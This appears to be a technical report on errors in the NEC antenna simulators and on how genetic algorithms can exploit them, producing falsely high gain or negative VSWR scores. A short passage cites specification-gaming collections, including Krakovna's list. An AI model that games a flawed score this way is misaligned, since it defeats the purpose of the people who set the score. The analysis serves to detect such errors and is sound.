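### Junctions between wires of different radius

Many antennas use tubing that gets thinner towards the tips. NEC-2 converges to the wrong current at each junction where the radius changes. The error mostly affects the reactance (the imaginary part of the impedance), which determines the antenna's resonant frequency.

*An Experimental and Computer Modeling Study of Stepped Radius Monopole Antennas* (Yim, 1988) compares simulations with measurements of seven upright rods, each eight feet (2.44 metres) tall, on a ground plane 30 feet square. Yim measured the rods' input impedance at five frequencies from 27 to 31 MHz, repeated the measurements four times and averaged them. He then modelled the rods with a version of NEC that predates NEC-4 and with MININEC, a smaller moment-method program for personal computers that uses a different formulation.

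For a uniform rod with a radius of an eighth of an inch, the simulations agreed closely with the measurements, except for the reactance at the lower frequencies. For most of the stepped rods, NEC calculated the resistance well but not the reactance:

| Radii of the sections, from base to tip or the reverse (inches) | Largest ratio at a step | Error in NEC's reactance (ohms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/8 | 2 | about 20 |
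| 1/2, 1/4 | 2 | about 20, or 30 with the extended kernel |
| 1, 15/16, 7/8 | 1.07 | about 15 |
| 1, 15/16, 7/8, 13/16, 3/4 | 1.08 | about 10 |

The errors are large for antennas whose resistance is only a few tens of ohms. Yim concluded that MININEC matched the measurements best and NEC worst. Replacing a stepped rod with a uniform one of average radius did not help, and left the reactance off by about 20 ohms for the thinnest stepped rod. But the steps may not explain all of the error in the last two rows. Those rods were up to eight times as thick as the only uniform rod Yim measured, so he had no thick uniform rod for comparison.

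The same fault can also change the gain. Cebik modelled aluminium dipoles for 14 MHz in NEC-2, first with their real steps and then with a uniform rod of equivalent length and radius:

| Diameters from tip to centre (inches) | Gain with steps (dBi) | Gain of equivalent rod (dBi) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 1.0 (step far from centre) | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| 0.75, 1.0 (step near centre) | 2.22 | 2.13 |
| 0.75, 1.0, 1.25 | 2.32 | 2.13 |
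| 0.75, 1.0, 2.5 | 2.82 | 2.13 |

The last dipole gains almost 0.7 dB from the error alone.

Most commercial versions of NEC-2 automatically replace a stepped element with an equivalent uniform rod, using equations by David Leeson. Engineers can also make the substitution by hand. Bauerle, in *Accurate Modeling of Stepped-Radii Antennas*, did this for an eight-element antenna covering 10 to 30 MHz, taking the lengths of the uniform elements from ELNEC, another moment-method program. But the correction requires a straight element, and often a source at its centre, so it cannot be used for bent or branching antennas.

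NEC-4 largely corrects the errors caused by steps in diameter along straight wires, provided that the segments are short enough for the size of the step. It does not correct the errors at corners where a thick wire meets a thin one. In *Notes on Two Limitations of NEC-4*, Cebik modelled a square loop for 28.5 MHz with half-inch tubing at the top and bottom and 0.08-inch wire at the sides. As he increased the number of segments per side from 21 to 121, the gain stayed between 3.52 and 3.54 dBi, but the reactance rose from −13 to +22 ohms and had not converged.

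To find out which program to trust, Cebik built a similar loop for 146 MHz, with horizontal bars three-quarters of an inch thick and thin vertical wires. It resonated when the vertical wires were 33.75 inches long, give or take about three-eighths of an inch. MININEC had predicted 33.7 inches, NEC-4 32.2 (about 5 per cent too short) and NEC-2 29.15 (about 14 per cent too short). Symmetrical arrangements, such as equal spokes around the end of a rod, are an exception. NEC-2 and MININEC agreed within 1 to 2 per cent on the length of the spokes, and Cebik confirmed the models by measurement.

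The largest discrepancy occurs in a folded dipole, which consists of two parallel wires joined at both ends with the source in one of them. If the fed wire has diameter d₁, the other has diameter d₂ and their centres are a distance s apart, the impedance exceeds that of a single-wire dipole by a factor of about

[1 + ln(2s/d₁) / ln(2s/d₂)]²

With a thin fed wire of 0.08 inches, a second wire of half an inch and a spacing of three inches, the factor is about 7.5 and the expected impedance is about 533 ohms. Cebik obtained these results at 28.5 MHz:

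| Program | Gain (dBi) | Impedance (ohms) |
|---|---|---|
| MININEC | 2.21 | 530.5 + j1.5 |
| NEC-2 | 0.69 | 375.2 + j25.8 |
| NEC-4 | 1.59 | 462.6 + j17.4 |

When both wires were half an inch thick, all three programs gave a gain of 2.22 dBi and about 286 ohms. With unequal wires, NEC-2 understated the gain by 1.5 dB, whereas it had overstated the gain of the stepped dipoles. Changing the number of segments can also reverse the error. With only five segments on each long wire, NEC-4's gain rose to 2.64 dBi, above the correct value.

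Cebik attributes the error to the close parallel wires, but the two corners where the thick wire meets a thin end wire could also cause it. The spacing between the parallel wires is six times the larger diameter, so crowding should be slight. His test does not separate the two causes, and he suspects they share a mechanism. Such corners are sensitive to the model's assumptions. At 28.5 MHz, the charge condition assigns the thick wire about 32 per cent more charge per unit length than the thin one, whatever the angle between them. An encoding that gives every wire the same radius avoids these errors.

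### Small loops and sources near a junction

Wires that join end to end can form closed loops, and NEC models small loops poorly. Cebik puts the lower limit for NEC-2 at a circumference of about 0.1 wavelengths. The risk of error depends on whether the loop contains the source. In Burke's tests of NEC-4, the reactive part of a fed loop's input admittance remained correct down to a circumference of about a millionth of a wavelength. For an unfed loop beside a driven dipole, the results were wrong at a circumference just under one wavelength.

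NEC-4 fails on the unfed loop because a false voltage drives currents around it. Burke modified the program to sample the field at up to nine points per segment instead of one. The modified program worked down to a frequency about ten times lower, but took longer to set up its equations. NEC-5 instead calculates the electric potential at the centre of each segment and uses the differences between neighbouring centres. These differences add up to zero around a closed loop, so no false voltage appears. In the same test, NEC-5 gave the correct trend down to a circumference of 0.00004 wavelengths. It still fails at low enough frequencies, and for the resistive part of a fed loop's admittance it fails at a higher frequency than NEC-4 does.

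Sources near junctions cause a different problem. NEC-2 and NEC-4 place the source on a segment, which should be the same length as its neighbours. If several wires meet at the feed point, no single segment feeds them all. Cebik recommends inserting a short common wire, at least 0.02 wavelengths long with three segments, and making the adjoining segments about the same length. This can conflict with the limit on thickness. At 1,600 MHz, 0.02 wavelengths is about 3.7 millimetres, so each segment would be about 1.2 millimetres long. Such segments are too short for a wire with a radius of 1 millimetre, even under the looser limit of the reduced kernel.

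Making the segments on either side of the source segment the same length as it reduces the error in NEC-4 but does not always eliminate it. Burke found this when he placed three short segments in the middle of a dipole with longer segments elsewhere. NEC-5 places the source at the end of a segment, and the impedance it calculated barely changed when he varied the segment lengths.

The error can be much larger where a wire meets a metal surface. In *Some Modifications to the Numerical Electromagnetics Code and their Effects*, Hubing and Kauffman modelled a T-shaped wire on a metal box at 300 MHz. NEC-2 gave an impedance of 181 + j218 ohms with the source on the segment that touched the box. When they divided that segment into three and put the source on the middle one, at the same height, the impedance changed to 176 − j413 ohms. Neither value was correct. Their modified program gave 174 +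 j272 ohms, consistent with a measurement on a copper model. NEC-5 treats such joints differently, and Burke found good agreement with published measurements of a rod on a box. Antennas over NEC's infinite ground plane avoid the problem because the program replaces the plane with a mirror image of the wires.

### Which errors the program reports

NEC-2 checks that its input makes sense as data, but hardly checks whether the geometry suits its approximations. *Section VIII* of the user's guide lists 46 messages, few of which concern the arrangement of wires:

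| Geometry | Response of NEC-2 |
|---|---|
| A segment has zero length or zero radius | Stops with an error |
| A segment extends below the ground plane or lies in it | Stops with an error |
| A segment crosses a plane in which the user reflects the structure | Stops with an error |
| More than 30 segments meet at a junction | Reports a connection error |
| Two segments coincide | May report a nearly singular matrix, then continues |
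| Wires cross away from segment ends | No message |
| Wires run too close or meet at too sharp an angle | No message |
| The radius changes at a junction | No message |
| A loop is very small | No message |

The message about coinciding segments refers to a problem in the matrix, not in the wires. Two identical segments produce two nearly identical equations, which the program cannot solve reliably. Wires that merely cross rarely cause this problem, so the program usually returns results as normal.

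Most people use NEC through front ends, which make up for only some of its shortcomings. Several correct for stepped radii on straight elements. Peng and colleagues used GEOM, a program developed at Arizona State University, to display models and automate parts of building them. EZNEC, a popular commercial front end, displays connections at the ends of wires, but not those that its NEC-2 engine makes where segment boundaries happen to coincide partway along two wires. Changing either wire's length or number of segments can remove the hidden connection.

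A user can find a missing connection by checking NEC-2's output. According to *Section IV* of the guide, the program prints a table of every junction where three or more wires meet. It also prints, for each end of each segment, the number of a segment connected there, or zero if the end is free. Two wires that cross without connecting have no entry in the junction table. A genetic algorithm that reads only the gain and impedance from the output skips this information.

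## Why can a broken modelling rule raise an antenna's score?

A genetic algorithm usually takes gain and impedance from NEC's output, and both depend on the current at the feed point. The computed current there is easily wrong, for example when short segments cause false oscillations near the source. If the error makes the antenna appear to take in less power than it radiates, the reported gain is too high in every direction.

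### From the feed current to the gain

NEC applies a known voltage V at the feed and calculates the current I there. The average power flowing into the antenna is

P_in = ½ Re(V I*) = ½ |I|² R

V and I are peak values, Re denotes the real part, the asterisk denotes the complex conjugate, and R is the resistive part of the input impedance V/I. Gain measures the radiation in one direction relative to P_in, while directivity measures it relative to the radiated power, P_rad. The radiation depends on the currents on the whole antenna, but P_in depends only on the current at the feed.

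Suppose NEC calculates the right distribution of current along a dipole but the wrong resistance. The true resistance is 72 ohms, so a feed current of 1 ampere delivers 36 watts, and an antenna without losses radiates all of it. If NEC calculates 36 ohms instead, the input power comes out as 18 watts, while the same currents still radiate 36. The gain doubles in every direction, which is 3 dB of false gain, and the directivity stays the same. A half-wave dipole with a true gain of about 2.2 dBi would appear to have 5.2. In general,

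false gain in dB = 10 log₁₀(R_true / R_calculated)

When Burke varied the length of the fed segment on a dipole in NEC-4, the radiated power no longer equalled the input power if that segment and its neighbours had different lengths. He attributed the error to the input resistance, because the total radiated power is insensitive to errors in the current. In NEC-5, varying the length hardly changed the balance between the two powers.

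Linden noticed a similar effect in designs with crossing wires and warned that they can show no gain or falsely high gain, though the directivity is "often still correct". He did not trace the cause, but an error in the input power would have this effect.

### The average gain test

According to *NEC Output*, NEC-2 calculates the radiated power it prints by subtracting losses from the input power. The radiated power and losses therefore always add up to the input power, even when the input power is wrong, so the printed figure cannot be used to detect the mismatch.

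The average gain test adds up the radiation in all directions instead. If the directions cover a solid angle Ω, the average is

average gain = (4π/Ω) × (P_rad / P_in)

An antenna without losses should have an average gain of 1 in free space, where the average is taken over a full sphere with a solid angle of 4π. Over a perfect ground plane, all the power goes into the upper hemisphere, whose solid angle is 2π, so the average should be 2. The user must first set the resistance of all wires and loads to zero, because power lost as heat would also lower the average.

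One card in the input file requests the average gain calculation. In *The Average Gain Test Revisited*, Cebik applied it to a thin dipole in free space, sampling the whole sphere in one-degree steps. The result was 0.9957 with nine segments and 1.0000 with 101. Steps of two degrees or half a degree changed the result by less than 0.0001, though antennas with narrow beams need finer sampling.

Cebik, in *The Average Gain Test*, gives one proposed grading of the results. The middle column below converts each range to decibels:

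| Average gain in free space | Error in reported gain (dB) | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.05 | −0.22 to +0.21 | Likely to be highly accurate |
| 0.90 to 0.95, or 1.05 to 1.10 | up to −0.46 or +0.41 | Usable for most purposes |
| 0.80 to 0.90, or 1.10 to 1.20 | up to −0.97 or +0.79 | Possibly useful, but needs improvement |
| Below 0.80 or above 1.20 | larger | Questionable |

The result can also serve as a correction. If only the input resistance is wrong, the average gain in free space equals R_true/R_calculated. Multiplying the reported resistance by it gives the true resistance, and subtracting its decibel value from the reported gain gives the true gain. Cebik tried this on a 14 MHz dipole with a shorter, unfed rod beside it, both an inch thick. The corrected values here follow from his figures:

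| Spacing (inches) | Reported gain (dBi) | Reported resistance (ohms) | Average gain | Corrected gain (dBi) | Corrected resistance (ohms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.2 | 75 | 1.0003 | 2.2 | 75 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 74 | 1.0628 | 2.1 | 79 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 61 | 1.2942 | 2.2 | 79 |

Moving the rod from 12 inches to 2 inches raised the reported gain by 1.1 dB, and almost all of the increase was false. For comparison, Linden calculated that his best Yagi with a boom 5.16 wavelengths long had 0.6 dB more gain than a conventional one of the same length. An algorithm that rewards gain could therefore raise the score more by moving two rods close together than by improving the antenna.

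The close spacing may not be the only cause. The rods are two inches apart, or about two diameters, and current crowding is still moderate at that distance. Their segments may also have been misaligned, because the rods differ in length. Cebik lists misalignment as a source of error that commercial versions of NEC may not detect.

The correction works less well when the current distribution is also wrong. For another folded dipole with unequal wires, Cebik got a gain of 0.97 dBi and a resistance of just under 400 ohms from NEC-2, against correct values of about 2.2 dBi and 530 ohms. Applying the average gain of 0.75 corrects the gain to 2.2 dBi but lowers the resistance to under 300 ohms, further from the correct value. NEC-2 probably divided the current wrongly between the two wires, so the current at the feed was out of proportion to the total.

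A model of a two-element Yagi with stepped rods had an average gain of 1.25 and a reported gain of 6.2 dBi. Replacing the rods with equivalent uniform ones reduced the reported gain to 5.8 dBi, whereas dividing the original gain by the average gain would give 5.2 dBi. The replacement also changed the ratio of forward to backward radiation from about 8 dB to 10.6 dB, so the original model had the wrong radiation pattern as well as the wrong input power.

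Some faulty models pass the test. Cebik gives three examples:

| Model | Average gain | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Square loop with thick horizontal and thin vertical wires | 0.9915 | Impedance changes widely with the number of segments |
| Right-angled triangle fed at a corner | 0.96 | Passes even with too few segments for a reliable result |
| Folded X-shaped beam antenna with thick arms and thin tails | 0.9641 | Results do not converge at any number of segments tried |

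In these models, the input and radiated powers nearly agree even though other results are unreliable. Comparing the two powers can also fail to reveal errors in reactance, because reactance does not contribute to average power.

A good result also doesn't mean that the antenna can be built. If two wires cross without connecting, and no match point lies inside the other wire, NEC may correctly calculate the currents on two insulated wires. The powers then balance, but an antenna made of bare wire would behave differently. Cebik writes in *Some Basic Guideline Graphics for NEC* that the average gain test and the convergence test (repeating the calculation with more segments) together give a good but not decisive indication. He also recommends checking the model against NEC's limits and against experiments.

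### Negative resistance

The calculated resistance can even fall below zero. The formula for input power then gives a negative number, as if the antenna were sending power back into the cable. An antenna without an amplifier cannot do this, but the usual formulas for mismatch still return a value. For an antenna of impedance Z on a cable of impedance Z₀, the reflection coefficient Γ and the VSWR are

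Γ = (Z − Z₀) / (Z + Z₀)

VSWR = (1 + |Γ|) / (1 − |Γ|)

With Z = −10 ohms and Z₀ = 50 ohms, Γ is −60/40, or −1.5, so the reflected wave would be 1.5 times as strong as the incoming one. The VSWR is 2.5/(−0.5), or −5. A program that minimises VSWR ranks this antenna above one with a perfect match, whose VSWR is 1.

The effect of a growing error is easiest to see for an antenna with a true resistance of 40 ohms and no reactance:

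| Calculated resistance (ohms) | False gain (dB) | VSWR on a 50-ohm cable |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 16 | 50 |
| −1 | undefined | −50 |
| −10 | undefined | −5 |

As the resistance falls towards zero, the VSWR gets worse, but just below zero it becomes the best possible score. A search that improves a design in small steps would tend to stop short of zero. Crossover and mutation make larger changes, so a genetic algorithm can jump to a negative resistance.

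*Generalized Antenna Algorithm* (jtklenke, 2020), a hobbyist's project log on Hackaday, reports such results from an attempt to evolve an antenna for 108 to 400 MHz. Each design was a list of points in a rectangle about 25 centimetres tall and 60 wide, joined by wires to form an outline. The simulation failed when wires crossed or ran too close together, and some configurations returned a negative VSWR. The hobbyist traced the negative values to a negative real part of the impedance and gave those designs a high VSWR as a penalty. An earlier encoding, restricted to scimitar-shaped antennas, had not needed the penalty because its limits allowed only working shapes.

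The informal log shows that the problem can arise in practice, but it doesn't give the faulty geometries or how often they occurred. The penalty also catches only extreme cases. An antenna whose resistance NEC calculates as 10 ohms instead of 40 still has a positive VSWR and 6 dB of false gain.

Including gain in the score may partly protect against negative resistance. NEC-2 prints −999.99 dB when the gain ratio is very small, and probably also when it is negative, because a negative number has no logarithm. An algorithm that rewards gain would then reject a design with negative resistance. The risk is greatest when the score depends on VSWR alone.

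### Which scores reward the error

False gain helps a design only if the score depends on absolute gain. Suppose every gain in a pattern is too high by e decibels. The average is then also too high by e, and the difference between each gain and the average does not change:

(gain + e) − (average + e) = gain − average

A uniform error therefore does not change a score built on these differences, such as the one Linden used for his crooked-wire antennas, as long as the gains are in decibels. If they were plain power ratios, halving every gain would divide the squared differences by four, and the algorithm would favour designs whose gain NEC understated. A uniform error also does not change measures of unwanted radiation relative to the main beam, whether they are in decibels or ratios.

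For his high-gain Yagis, Linden rewarded absolute gain. The score, which the algorithm minimised, was

F = −G + C × VSWR

where G is the forward gain in decibels, and C is 0.1 for a VSWR below 3 and 1 above it. Each decibel of false gain improves this score by one point. The VSWR term sometimes limits the benefit. If the true resistance is 40 ohms, the calculated value can fall to about 17 ohms before the VSWR reaches 3, by which point the false gain is 3.8 dB. Below that, the heavier penalty cancels most of the advantage.

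The VSWR term can also add to the benefit. If NEC calculates 50 ohms for an antenna whose true resistance is 100 ohms, the design gets 3 dB of false gain and also appears perfectly matched. Linden included VSWR because the algorithm otherwise produced antennas with extremely low impedances. He attributed these to supergain, a high gain that depends on currents too strong for real metal to sustain.

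His score for the Arecibo feed also rewarded absolute gain. He later tried branching tree antennas on the same problem and considered their high reported gains almost certainly false.

Only a measurement of absolute gain can reveal this kind of error. For his monopole with a folded section, Linden measured only the relative gain in different directions, since he was mainly interested in the pattern. The results confirmed the pattern, but they would have looked the same if NEC-2 had overstated the gain by 3 dB in every direction.

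### Does a genetic algorithm need only a correct ranking?

Linden's argument that a correct ranking is enough can hold in practice when the geometry is restricted, as his Yagis show. He measured quarter-scale models of the genetic and conventional Yagis with booms of 5.16 wavelengths:

| Antenna | Calculated gain at 432 MHz (dBi) | Highest measured gain of the scale model (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic Yagi | 17.6 | 17.0 |
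| Conventional Yagi | 17.0 | 16.2 |

Both measured gains were lower than calculated, which Linden attributed to uncertainty in the gain of the reference antenna. The genetic Yagi's measured gain was still 0.8 dB higher than the other antenna's, a difference larger than the uncertainty of about 0.3 dB in the relative measurement. The parallel rods in its full-size design were at least 12.6 centimetres apart, about 20 times their thickness, so the design avoided the errors that arise when wires cross or run close together.

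Random errors cause a different problem, because selection favours designs whose gain happens to be overestimated. If the calculated gains of 4,000 equally good designs have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 dB, the highest calculated gain will be about 3.6 dB too high on average. The same would happen with any method that picks the best of 4,000 such estimates.

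An overestimated winner can still be a good antenna. If the true gains in the illustration also vary, with a standard deviation of 2 dB, the apparent winner will seem about 8 dB better than average. About 6.4 dB of that is real and 1.6 dB is error. With a perfect simulator, the search would have found a design 7.2 dB above average, so the errors lower the winner's true gain by only 0.8 dB. Linden's argument holds fairly well here, provided that the engineer does not trust the winning score.

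It fails when large errors are concentrated in one kind of geometry. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of the 4,000 designs have a flaw that makes NEC overstate their gain by 6 dB, and that NEC is exact for the rest. The best of the 40 flawed designs will typically appear 10.3 dB better than average, and the best of the others 7.2 dB. The flawed design ranks first, although its true gain is only 4.3 dB above average. Most of the ranking is correct, but the error is at the top, where the algorithm selects parents.

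Breeding then makes the problem worse, because children can inherit the crossing or close pair of wires that caused the error, along with the higher score. Over many generations, a flaw that was rare in the first population can become common. Repeating the simulation would expose random noise, but it does not expose this error because NEC gives the same result each time it simulates the same geometry.

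Linden had a similar failure when he tried to reduce the number of simulations for the folded monopole. He fitted a regression, a simple formula, to recent designs and their scores, then simulated only the new designs that it predicted would score well enough to become parents. This cut the number of NEC-2 runs by about 25 per cent, but designs with "phenomenal" predicted scores often "failed miserably" in simulation. The formula was extrapolating beyond the designs used to fit it, and selection picked out designs whose scores it greatly overestimated.

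NEC-2 simulations revealed those mistakes before the algorithm could select the designs as parents. When NEC-2 simulates a geometry incorrectly, the algorithm can't detect the error unless the engineer adds a check, such as a more accurate simulation or a measurement of absolute gain.

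## What happened when the algorithm could branch and cross wires?

Near the end of his thesis, Linden tried two encodings that let wires branch, form loops and cross. He added a rule against crossings to the flat version of one. The other encoded an antenna as a tree and had no such rule. It produced two designs with an implausible reported gain of 20.7 dBi.

### Separate chromosomes for points and connections

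In a genetic algorithm, a chromosome is the string or tree of numbers that encodes a design. Each crooked-wire antenna had one chromosome, a list of points that the program joined in order. Linden's multi-chromosome antennas had two. The first listed seven points in space, and the second specified up to eight wires between them. Six binary digits encoded each wire. Three chose its start and three chose its end from the seven listed points and the origin, where the source is. The first wire always started at the origin so that the source fed at least one wire.

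The program left out any wire that duplicated another or that started and ended at the same point. Several wires could meet at one point, and some could be unconnected to the rest, like the unfed rods of a Yagi antenna. Linden tried this encoding on the problem he had set for the crooked-wire antennas, radiating a circularly polarized wave evenly over the sky. The new antennas performed similarly to the crooked-wire ones but had quite different shapes.

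This three-dimensional version had no rule against crossings, but thin wires in a volume rarely touch by chance. Two wires of 1 millimetre radius, each joining two random points in a cube half a wavelength wide at 1,600 MHz, touch roughly 2 per cent of the time. Two wires between random points in a flat square cross about 23 per cent of the time.

Crossed wires cause errors in the gain that NEC-2 calculates, so Linden added a rule to the flat version that stops the program from drawing a wire across one already drawn. Without the rule, a random design of this kind would have about two crossings on average. The rule still allowed wires to run close together or meet at a sharp angle, and Linden claimed only that it limited the number of infeasible designs.

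He tried the flat antennas on the Arecibo feed problem and called the results "somewhat disappointing". He wrote that such structures seemed difficult to optimise and that the problem itself was very demanding.

### The Arecibo score

Astronomers wanted to use the 305-metre Arecibo dish to look for hydrogen in the early universe. Hydrogen emits radio waves at 1,420 MHz, but the expansion of the universe has stretched the waves from this distant gas about sixfold, so they arrive at around 235 MHz. The feed, the small antenna that collects the waves reflected by the dish, also had to reject interference from nearby radio and television towers. Linden wanted the feed's sensitivity to be at least 25 dB below its peak in every direction more than 70 degrees from the centre of the beam. He also wanted a beam about 50 degrees wide, a VSWR below 3 and as much gain as a beam that wide allows.

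He first tackled the problem with a Yagi, using the score

f = −G_L + C₁ × SLL² + Σ (C₂ × V_i)

where lower is better. G_L is the lowest forward gain at any simulated frequency, SLL is the level of the strongest sidelobe (a secondary beam) in the region to be protected, and V_i is the VSWR at frequency i. The weight C₁ changes at a sidelobe level of 25 dB, and C₂ changes at a VSWR of 3.

Absolute gain therefore affected the score, and each decibel of false gain added one point, as it did for the high-gain Yagis. But the score used the lowest gain across the simulated frequencies, so an error raised it only if the error appeared at all of them. For the Yagi, those frequencies were 223 and 243 MHz.

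The best Yagi had 13 rods over a ground plane and was 1.11 wavelengths long. Its calculated gain was between 10.4 and 11.0 dB from 219 to 251 MHz. Linden measured slightly less than 10 dB on a one-sixth scale model. After he corrected for power reflected at the feed, the measured gain was close to the calculated gain.

Lohn, Kraus and colleagues later returned to the same problem in *Evolutionary Optimization of Quadrifilar Helical and Yagi-Uda Antennas*. They also used parallel rods and rewarded a higher minimum gain, but dropped the sidelobe term. In 13 runs of 100 generations, with 6,000 antennas per generation, their best design had a calculated gain of only 12.5 dB over the ground plane at 235 MHz. This large search for absolute gain did not produce implausible results when the rods could not cross and had to stay at least five diameters apart.

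### The tree antennas

In the tree encoding, the root is at the origin and a wire joins each of the other nodes to its parent. A node with several children is a fork.

In the first runs, every wire was a single segment 0.075 wavelengths long, or about 96 millimetres at 235 MHz. Each node stored only the direction from its parent, and the program converted these directions to the coordinates NEC-2 needs. It built the first generation from random directions, with limits on the number of children per node and on the depth of the tree. During mating, two antennas exchanged single nodes or whole branches. Mutation could delete a branch, replace a node, or swap nodes or branches within a tree.

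The process did not check whether the space around a wire was free. A branch that moved to a new parent kept its shape and could land across existing wires. Changing one node near the root shifted everything beyond it. NEC-2 connects segments only at their ends, and each wire was a single segment, so wires that crossed anywhere else were treated as unconnected.

Linden also kept the trees almost flat, because the Arecibo feed needed linear polarization. He let the wires extend somewhat into the third dimension so that fewer would cross. But in a nearly flat antenna, wires that don't cross may still pass very close together.

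He published two of the resulting designs. Both looked chaotic but had smooth, regular radiation patterns, and both plots showed a maximum gain of 20.7 dBi. That is about 10 dB above the Yagi feed, or ten times the power density in the main beam. One of the trees had six layers, so no part of it could be more than 0.45 wavelengths from the origin. According to NEC-2, this small structure over a ground plane had 3 dB more gain than Linden's high-gain Yagi, whose boom was 5.16 wavelengths long.

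Linden thought that both trees almost certainly broke NEC-2's rule that wires may touch only at segment boundaries, and that the high gains were "in all likelihood false". He built neither antenna and reported no second simulation with the crossings removed.

Conservation of energy supports his judgement. The trees' target was a beam 60 degrees wide. A round beam with that width between its half-power points covers about 6.7 per cent of the sphere, and the gain inside it is at least half the maximum. A maximum of 20.7 dBi is a power ratio of about 117, so the beam alone would carry at least 0.067 × 117/2, or nearly four times the power fed in. Such a beam can have a gain of at most about 14.8 dBi. If the trees met their target, at least 6 dB of the reported gain was false, and a comparison with the Yagi suggests about 10 dB.

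Linden was more confident about the shape of the pattern, which he described as generally robust to such violations. This is plausible if the error was in the input power, but less certain for an antenna made of bare wire, because current would pass between the wires where they cross and could change the pattern. Linden still saw the regular patterns as a sign that this type of antenna had potential, though he thought these two antennas were too cumbersome for the telescope and very difficult to build.

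### Did the algorithm profit from the false gain?

If Linden scored the trees with the same formula as the Yagi, false gain directly improved their chances of becoming parents. He did not restate the formula when he described the trees. He wrote that he had applied them to the Arecibo feed problem, and his listed goals were a 60-degree beam, low sidelobes and linear polarization, but not gain.

The omission is only weak evidence that the score was different. Beamwidth is on the list, but the Yagi score had no term for it. Linden controlled it indirectly, through the reward for gain and the region in which he penalised sidelobes. He obtained linear polarization by keeping the trees almost flat. The list therefore seems to describe what he wanted from the antenna rather than the terms of the score. Just before this, when discussing the flat multi-chromosome antennas, he also referred to the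 Arecibo problem as set out in his Yagi chapter. These details support the reading that the score rewarded the false gain.

The VSWR term could have limited the benefit. If a 10 dB error came entirely from the calculated resistance, that resistance would be a tenth of the true value. On a 50-ohm cable, the calculated VSWR stays below 3 only if the calculated resistance is between about 17 and 150 ohms, so the true resistance would have to be between about 170 and 1,500 ohms. An algorithm searching thousands of branching shapes could find some in that range, but Linden gave no impedances for the two trees.

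The unconstrained geometry allowed wires to cross, and crossings that raised the gain probably improved an antenna's score. It is unknown how much selection increased the number of crossings, because Linden did not count them from one generation to the next or repeat the runs with a score that ignored absolute gain.

### The follow-up on hemispherical coverage

Encouraged by the smooth patterns, Linden next applied the trees to the hemispherical problem. The wires could now vary in length, and each node could have up to four children. He varied five settings and made 72 runs, enough to try every combination once:

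| Setting | Values tried | Predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of wires | 10, 18, 25 | 10 |
| Coordinates stored in each node | absolute, relative to parent | absolute |
| Share of antennas kept each generation | 35%, 65% | 35% |
| Mutation rate | 0.06%, 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Layers in the first generation | 2, 3, 4 | 4 |

From the results, Linden predicted that the best combination would reach a score of 1,173, where lower is better, after 3,489 simulations. When he ran it, it took an average of 3,425 simulations, close to the prediction, but the average score was 2,040. He did not explain the difference. The predicted best mutation rate lay between the two he had tried, so the prediction relied partly on interpolation. Picking the best of many uncertain predictions also tends to select one that is too optimistic.

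The score is the sum of squared differences between the gain in each of 1,188 directions and the average gain. Dividing by 1,188 and taking the square root gives the typical variation in decibels:

| Design | Score (low is better) | Typical variation (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-wire crooked antenna that Linden built | 330 | 0.5 |
| Linden's threshold for an acceptable design | 800 | 0.8 |
| Trees, predicted | 1,173 | 1.0 |
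| Trees, obtained | 2,040 | 1.3 |
| Average random crooked-wire design | 22,000 | 4.3 |

The trees were much better than random designs but did not reach the acceptable range. False gain could not have helped them much, because this score ignores errors that are equal in every direction. The one exception was for antennas that hardly radiated, which the program penalised by replacing any average gain below −10 dB with −10 dB. False gain could remove this penalty by raising the average to −10 dB, but raising it further brought no more benefit.

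The two experiments differed in design problem, wire lengths and polarization as well as in scoring, so they do not establish that the trees looked impressive only when the score rewarded absolute gain. Linden recommended restricting the trees so that they would obey the simulator's assumptions and be easier to assemble.

### Other recorded cases

Linden's two trees are the only clear case in these sources of evolved antennas with falsely high gain. The one related report describes negative VSWRs, an error that jtklenke caught and penalised, rather than a winning antenna that depended on such an error.

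Two other studies used scores that could have rewarded false gain, but neither reports any. In *Structure-Based Evolutionary Design Applied to Wire Antennas*, Casula and Mazzarella (2012) encoded branching antennas as trees, simulated them with NEC-2 and included absolute gain in the score. They discarded designs in which elements intersected or came too close together. In *Automated Synthesis of a Fixed-Length Loaded Symmetric Dipole Antenna*, Koza, Al-Sakran and colleagues (2007) scored designs only on the gain calculated by NEC-4. Their antenna was a straight wire with inductors and capacitors inserted along it, so it could not cross itself. Each generation had about 240,000 designs, and the best gain was 12.43 dBi, almost exactly the 12.41 dBi they estimated as the practical maximum.

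Collections of specification gaming examples include analogous cases but no second antenna case. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list compiled by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, has about 60 entries dating up to 2021, and none involves a wire antenna or NEC. Krakovna intended the list to be comprehensive, according to *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced it.

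One entry does involve radio waves. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that a genetic algorithm meant to produce an oscillator had instead made a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. That circuit was real hardware, so the result did not come from a simulator error. Another entry has a more similar mechanism. A genetic algorithm searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms placed all the atoms at the same point, a case the physics model handled wrongly. Like the crossing wires, the overlapping atoms were physically impossible, but the program accepted them and returned a good score.

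Similar antennas may exist in unpublished work. Lehman and colleagues collected such anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) and observed that researchers tend to share them only among themselves because the stories rarely fit a standard scientific paper.

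## Did the crooked-wire antennas that were built break the rules?

Linden and Altshuler built two crooked-wire antennas, and both radiated roughly as NEC-2 had predicted. Neither has crossing wires, but the seven-wire antenna has one very sharp joint that only just satisfies the rule against overlapping segments. The measurements provide little evidence of how well NEC-2 modelled that joint.

### The design problem

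The antenna had to receive right-hand circularly polarized waves at 1,600 MHz equally well from every direction more than 10 degrees above the horizon. Linden confined it to a cube half a wavelength (about 94 millimetres) on a side that stood on a ground plane. The chain of wires started at the feed point.

Five bits encoded each coordinate of a wire's end, which gave 32 levels about 3 millimetres apart. Linden chose this spacing because it was close to how accurately he could build the antenna. Each wire could therefore end at any of 32,768 points. Seven wires with three coordinates each needed 105 bits, which allowed about 4 × 10³¹ designs.

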